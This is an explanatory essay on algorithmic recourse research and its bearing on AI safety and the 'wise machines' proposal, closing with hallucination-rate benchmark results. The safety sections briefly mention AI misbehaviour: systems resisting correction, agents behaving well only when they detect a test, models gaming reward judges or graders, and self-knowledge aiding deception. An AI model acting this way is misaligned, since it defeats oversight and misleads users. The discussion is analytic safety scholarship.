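Karimi and colleagues proposed two ways to give advice that probably works. One assumes that the personal term is simply added on, which rules out the second world. It averages over many equations that fit the data and requires a larger safety margin when the predicted outcome is more uncertain. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates how the action affects similar people on average, so the advice is less personal. Both require a known causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which.

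*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026), which Karimi coauthored, drops this requirement. In its mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each causal graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under either, with slightly more effort.

Their first method looks for the easiest action that works under every graph that fits the data. The second accepts an action that works under a chosen share of them. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 rejected people, the strict method found advice for 341 people, and it worked for 251. The looser method, which required success under 80 per cent of the graphs, found advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184, because the true graph could be among those under which it failed. All 436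 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so a bank that ran only this check would think all its advice worked, when more than half of it failed.

The strict method can leave applicants without advice. In a partly synthetic loan study with eight candidate graphs, it found advice for 922 of 1,000 applicants when they could raise their savings directly, but for only 19 when they couldn't. Requiring the advice to work under half of the graphs raised the 19 to 202. Telling the other applicants that no reliable advice exists may be better than giving them a plan that is likely to fail.

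### What if things change before the person reapplies?

The causal calculation in the loan example kept the applicant's personal term fixed. Plečko and colleagues point out that people's circumstances change between attempts. In their example, a student fails an exam and plans to attend office hours before retaking it. The score depends on office hours, ability, stress and sleep. Suppose the student scored 0, the pass mark is 1 and office hours add 1 point. If nothing else changes, the student will just pass. If stress and sleep vary as they did before the first exam, the chance of passing is 50 per cent.

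Karimi's 2020 formulation is the special case in which nothing else changes. Plečko and colleagues show how to estimate how much else changes, using records of the same people before and after they act. Their method could be more useful than a more elaborate causal model because it tests advice on people who have tried to follow it.

Advice can also stop working because the wider world changes. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that for any fixed safety margin, there is a trend that will eventually make the advice fail. They propose forecasting how applicants' features will change and choosing an action that should still work at a later date. On simulated loan data with an added trend, this advice worked 72 per cent of the time at the end of the simulation, compared with 39 per cent for the best alternative, though its results varied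 widely between runs. On COMPAS, where the forecast underestimated the trend, it did worse than some simpler methods by the end. De Toni and colleagues note that banks rarely share their data on people who reapply, so outsiders cannot easily check how often such advice works.

### What if small differences change the decision?

The easiest action usually takes someone only just over the threshold, so a small error in their record could still get them rejected. One response is to train the classifier to be less sensitive to small differences in the record. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. Karimi was a coauthor, listed at the Max Planck Institute.

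They start from a person's "counterfactual twins", which are a causal model's predictions of what that person would be like if their race or gender were different. They then make small changes to each twin's other features and train the classifier to treat all of these profiles alike. On COMPAS, the share of people for whom some such profile would get a different decision fell from 21 to 6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 68 to 63 per cent. The trade-off was worse on partly synthetic loan data, where the share fell from 35 to 22 per cent and accuracy from 85 to 70 per cent. The method needs a causal model to construct the twins, and it doesn't guarantee that the trained classifier will treat them alike.

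## How does this work bear on the safety of advanced AI?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, publishes short statements by researchers on why they care about "AI existential safety". This means preventing AI from causing human extinction or another permanent catastrophe. Karimi writes in his statement that automated systems have caused unforeseen problems with robustness, fairness, security and privacy, and that these problems call for human oversight. He repeats his aim of trustworthy collaboration between people and machines, and gives algorithmic recourse as an example of relevant research because he sees it as a way to foster trust in AI.

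Karimi doesn't mention extinction or a loss of human control, and getting from loan applications to either takes some work.

### Does recourse help with existential risk?

Recourse assumes that a bad decision can be reversed, as when the applicant in the loan example loses some time and then reapplies. Recourse also assumes that the bank will honour its own rule, which is already doubtful when the bank cannot lend to everyone who qualifies. Existential risk concerns harm that nobody can reverse, often from systems that resist correction. A system pursuing its own goals would have no reason to give people honest advice on how to change its decisions, or to honour that advice if they followed it.

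Recourse also differs from oversight in that the applicant changes to satisfy the model, which stays as it is, whereas in oversight people change the model or switch it off. If a bank's model is biased against part-time workers, good recourse advice might be to work full time, which would get some of them loans but leave the bias in place. Contesting the decision, by asking someone with authority to overrule it because it was wrong, is much closer to oversight. Karimi's seminar question about how people can "recover from or overturn" a bad decision covers both recourse and contesting, but most of his technical work is about recourse.

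I think the best case for a link goes through institutions.

An organisation that lets people contest automated decisions has to record what its system did, be able to find out why, and give someone the power to overrule it. A company or government would need the same things to catch and stop a more dangerous system, and it can practise on small, frequent mistakes. Complaints can also reveal patterns. A regulator might detect bias that a single refused applicant couldn't, by comparing how much thousands of applicants would have to change to be accepted. If people hand over decisions to AI one office at a time, keeping the power to overrule each system could help prevent a loss of control that nobody chose.

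The technical methods might help too. Before releasing an AI agent, safety engineers could use a search like the one behind counterfactual explanations to find inputs that would lead it to, say, delete a customer's files. They would need access to the agent but not its cooperation. However, an agent's possible inputs are far more varied than the entries on a loan form, and an agent that could tell a test from real use might behave well in every test.

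All of this helps only while people can still correct the system. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a framework for AI decision-making, deals with irreversible harm more directly by requiring an agent to check whether an action can be undone before it deletes, publishes or sends anything.

### What would make a machine wise?

Karimi's fullest treatment of AI safety is a joint opinion article, *Imagining and building wise machines*. In it, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser, and that more wisdom would make it safer. The article contains no experiments. They first posted it in 2024 and published it in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. The corresponding authors, Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, are psychologists at Waterloo. The other co-authors are Yoshua Bengio, Nick Chater, Tobias Gerstenberg, Kate Larson,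 Sydney Levine, Melanie Mitchell, Iyad Rahwan and Bernhard Schölkopf, so no particular claim can be attributed to Karimi alone.

Johnson and colleagues use "wisdom" to mean a set of abilities for handling intractable problems, which analytic methods such as optimisation can't solve. In the May 2025 preprint, they listed seven things that can make a problem intractable.

| Kind of problem | What makes it intractable |
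|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake don't fit on a single scale |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what the person wants |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them sensible probabilities |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results |
| Non-stationary | The underlying process keeps changing |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far beyond past experience or data |
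| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take an infeasible amount of computing |

People handle such problems partly with object-level strategies, which produce a possible answer. These include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal procedures such as a medical risk score. But these strategies often conflict, as the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. People therefore also need metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones: getting the information a strategy requires, choosing between strategies that disagree, and checking that the result makes sense.

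Johnson and colleagues consider a group of skills they call "perspectival metacognition" to be the weak point of current AI. For example, Daphne, a leading cardiologist, doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She recognises this (intellectual humility) and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking). She considers whether the case is so unusual that the colleague's expertise doesn't apply (context adaptability), and eventually adopts the colleague's view (epistemic deference). The group also includes imagining different ways that events could unfold and balancing people's competing interests. Johnson and colleagues distinguish these skills from others, such as monitoring one's memory, that help with tasks that have a clear right answer.

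### The claimed benefits

Johnson and colleagues expect wiser AI to be more robust because it would notice when it was treating similar cases inconsistently, look for gaps in its training data, and lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations. They also expect it to cooperate better because it would be better at judging what others will do and whose information to trust. Credible promises are harder for AI to make. People trust each other's promises partly because breaking them brings shame, guilt and a bad reputation, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not share people's emotions.

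The benefit for explainability depends on whether people can observe their own reasoning, which is unsettled. If they can, an AI with similar access could report why it did something. In the 2025 preprint, Johnson and colleagues wrote that explainability would then come "for free", a phrase they dropped from the published version. If people mostly infer their reasons afterwards, an AI might offer at most a useful story. That would not meet the standard in Karimi's 2026 position paper, in which an explanation is correct only if it matches the true causal model. The published article also cites evidence that current models often give explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers.

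The paper describes the main safety risks for now as ordinary failures, such as a shoddy surgical robot or a biased parole algorithm. An AI with well-calibrated confidence and an accurate picture of its own weaknesses could recognise when it was likely to fail. A parole board could then review those cases first. This seems the most practical of the proposed benefits and the closest to Karimi's work on recourse.

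### Aligning strategies instead of values

Johnson and colleagues also discuss the worry that a superintelligent AI could pursue the wrong goals and be hard to stop. The usual response is alignment, which means ensuring that an AI pursues the goals its users intend. They doubt that this is a clear target, because people disagree about whether a chatbot should only give accurate information or also avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes, and about whether to increase average or total well-being. Today's values may also be mistaken, since values have changed a lot even in recent history. Building today's values into AI could hold back moral progress.

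They suggest aligning AI with good ways of reasoning, alongside or perhaps instead of aligning it with values. One such way of reasoning is a bias towards inaction, where an AI refrains from an action that risks harm by any one of several conflicting standards. The AI would need metacognition to learn what those standards are and to avoid overconfidence. They also want institutions to guide AI, much as governments and markets ideally channel people's competing interests. People and machines would continue to revise their values. Procedures for contesting automated decisions could be one of these institutions, which gives recourse a clearer role than it has in Karimi's statement on existential safety.

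This still requires choosing values. Someone has to decide which standards count, because an AI that deferred to every standard anyone holds would do almost nothing. Inaction can also be harmful, for instance if a medical system withholds a warning. Balancing people's interests also means deciding whose interests matter.

Good reasoning can serve bad goals. One example of wisdom in this research is a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what went wrong. The same habit would help someone plan a fraud. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* raises the possibility that accurate self-awareness could help a model deceive people.

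Johnson and colleagues find some reassurance in evidence that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good. But this is a correlation among humans, who depend on one another and have reputations to protect, and an AI could learn the reasoning without the motives. They accept that AI wisdom might turn out very different from human wisdom. They argue that trying to build it is still clearly better than continuing to make AI more capable without it, though they grant that it would add risk compared with halting all AI progress. They also expect AI to remain a collaborative tool "at least in the medium term", which is hard to reconcile with their observation that AI systems increasingly act as agents.

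### How could developers build and test it?

Developers usually train a model by rewarding its outputs, so it can learn to give answers that please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest first training a model to recognise when a strategy such as humility is appropriate, then training it to use that strategy. Another option is to ask the model for a strategy and an answer, and reward it only when both are right. This may not solve the problem, because a model could learn to name the approved strategy without using it.

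The authors also consider the possibility that no amount of training would be enough. A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time, with no feedback from later layers of the network to earlier ones, and they suspect that this makes it hard for the model to reflect on its own reasoning. Their ideas for new designs include:

- checkpoints where the model pauses and seeks outside verification if its confidence is too low
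- reliability scores for sources, which fall when a source leads to errors
- a separate module that chooses between strategies or checks the reasoning for contradictions
- several independent AI systems that have to agree, or survive a debate, before acting on an important task.

To measure wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would adapt the social dilemmas psychologists use with people and have human raters score the reasoning as well as the choice. The dilemmas would need new details, since models may have seen the published ones in training. They would also add problems that AI agents could face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Raters would still see only the reasoning a model wrote down, which might not be the reasoning it used. Johnson and colleagues accept that no benchmark can replace real-world experience, and they conclude that society should integrate such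 systems slowly. According to the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, the next steps include working with industry on computational models of human wisdom.

### Do current models admit ignorance?

Johnson and colleagues write that models often "hallucinate" an answer rather than admit ignorance, citing a 2024 survey. More recent evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The researchers gave models no search tools and asked them difficult questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. They instructed the models to answer only if confident and told them that declining was better than being wrong.

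The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined to answer or got partly right. The rate therefore shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

In November 2026, the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, it was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). So the claim is still true of some leading models but not of others. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50 per cent, so the newer model guessed more often even though it scored higher on Artificial Analysis' overall index. This fits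 the authors' view that AI can get smarter without getting wiser. But the Gemini results suggest that language models can learn to decline to answer without the kind of redesign the authors consider.

These figures are easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The table shows results as a share of all questions for the three models with enough published figures. The shares of wrong answers and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from the hallucination rates and overall scores.

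| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

For every 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can identify which questions it would get wrong, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. If a model answered 100 questions and got 60 right and 40 wrong, its rate would be 100 per cent (40 out of 40). If it instead declined half of them at random, it would get about 30 right and 20 wrong. Its rate would fall to about 29 per cent (20 out of 70), though it would be no better at identifying its likely errors.

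Gemini 4 Carbon must have had some ability to tell which questions it could answer, though, because random refusals can't plausibly explain its result. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 93 per cent of the answers it gave were correct. If it had declined at random, it could have got a similar share of the whole test right by answering everything, which seems very unlikely on questions this hard.

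It's less clear what that ability consists of. A model might decline all questions about obscure subjects. This would often work, but it would fail on easy questions about obscure subjects and hard questions about familiar ones. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examines this by training models to predict their own accuracy. According to its introduction, such shortcuts could fail in unfamiliar or adversarial situations, even if a model does well on standard benchmarks.

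AA-Omniscience also covers only a small part of metacognition. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), psychologists usually describe metacognition as a loop in which people monitor their own thinking and use the result to control what they do next. An AI agent with this ability would know when to check a fact, change its approach, ask for help or stop. In AA-Omniscience, the only such choice is whether to answer. It involves no competing interests or conflicting advice, so it provides little evidence about most of what Johnson and colleagues mean by wisdom. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of the wider research, concludes that it remains unclear how far models have metacognitive abilities and whether these are genuine or imitate memorised patterns.

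Some of the missing abilities matter a lot in ordinary use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would reward, even when the user wanted something else. This is one writer's assessment, but a test of factual recall wouldn't detect the problem.
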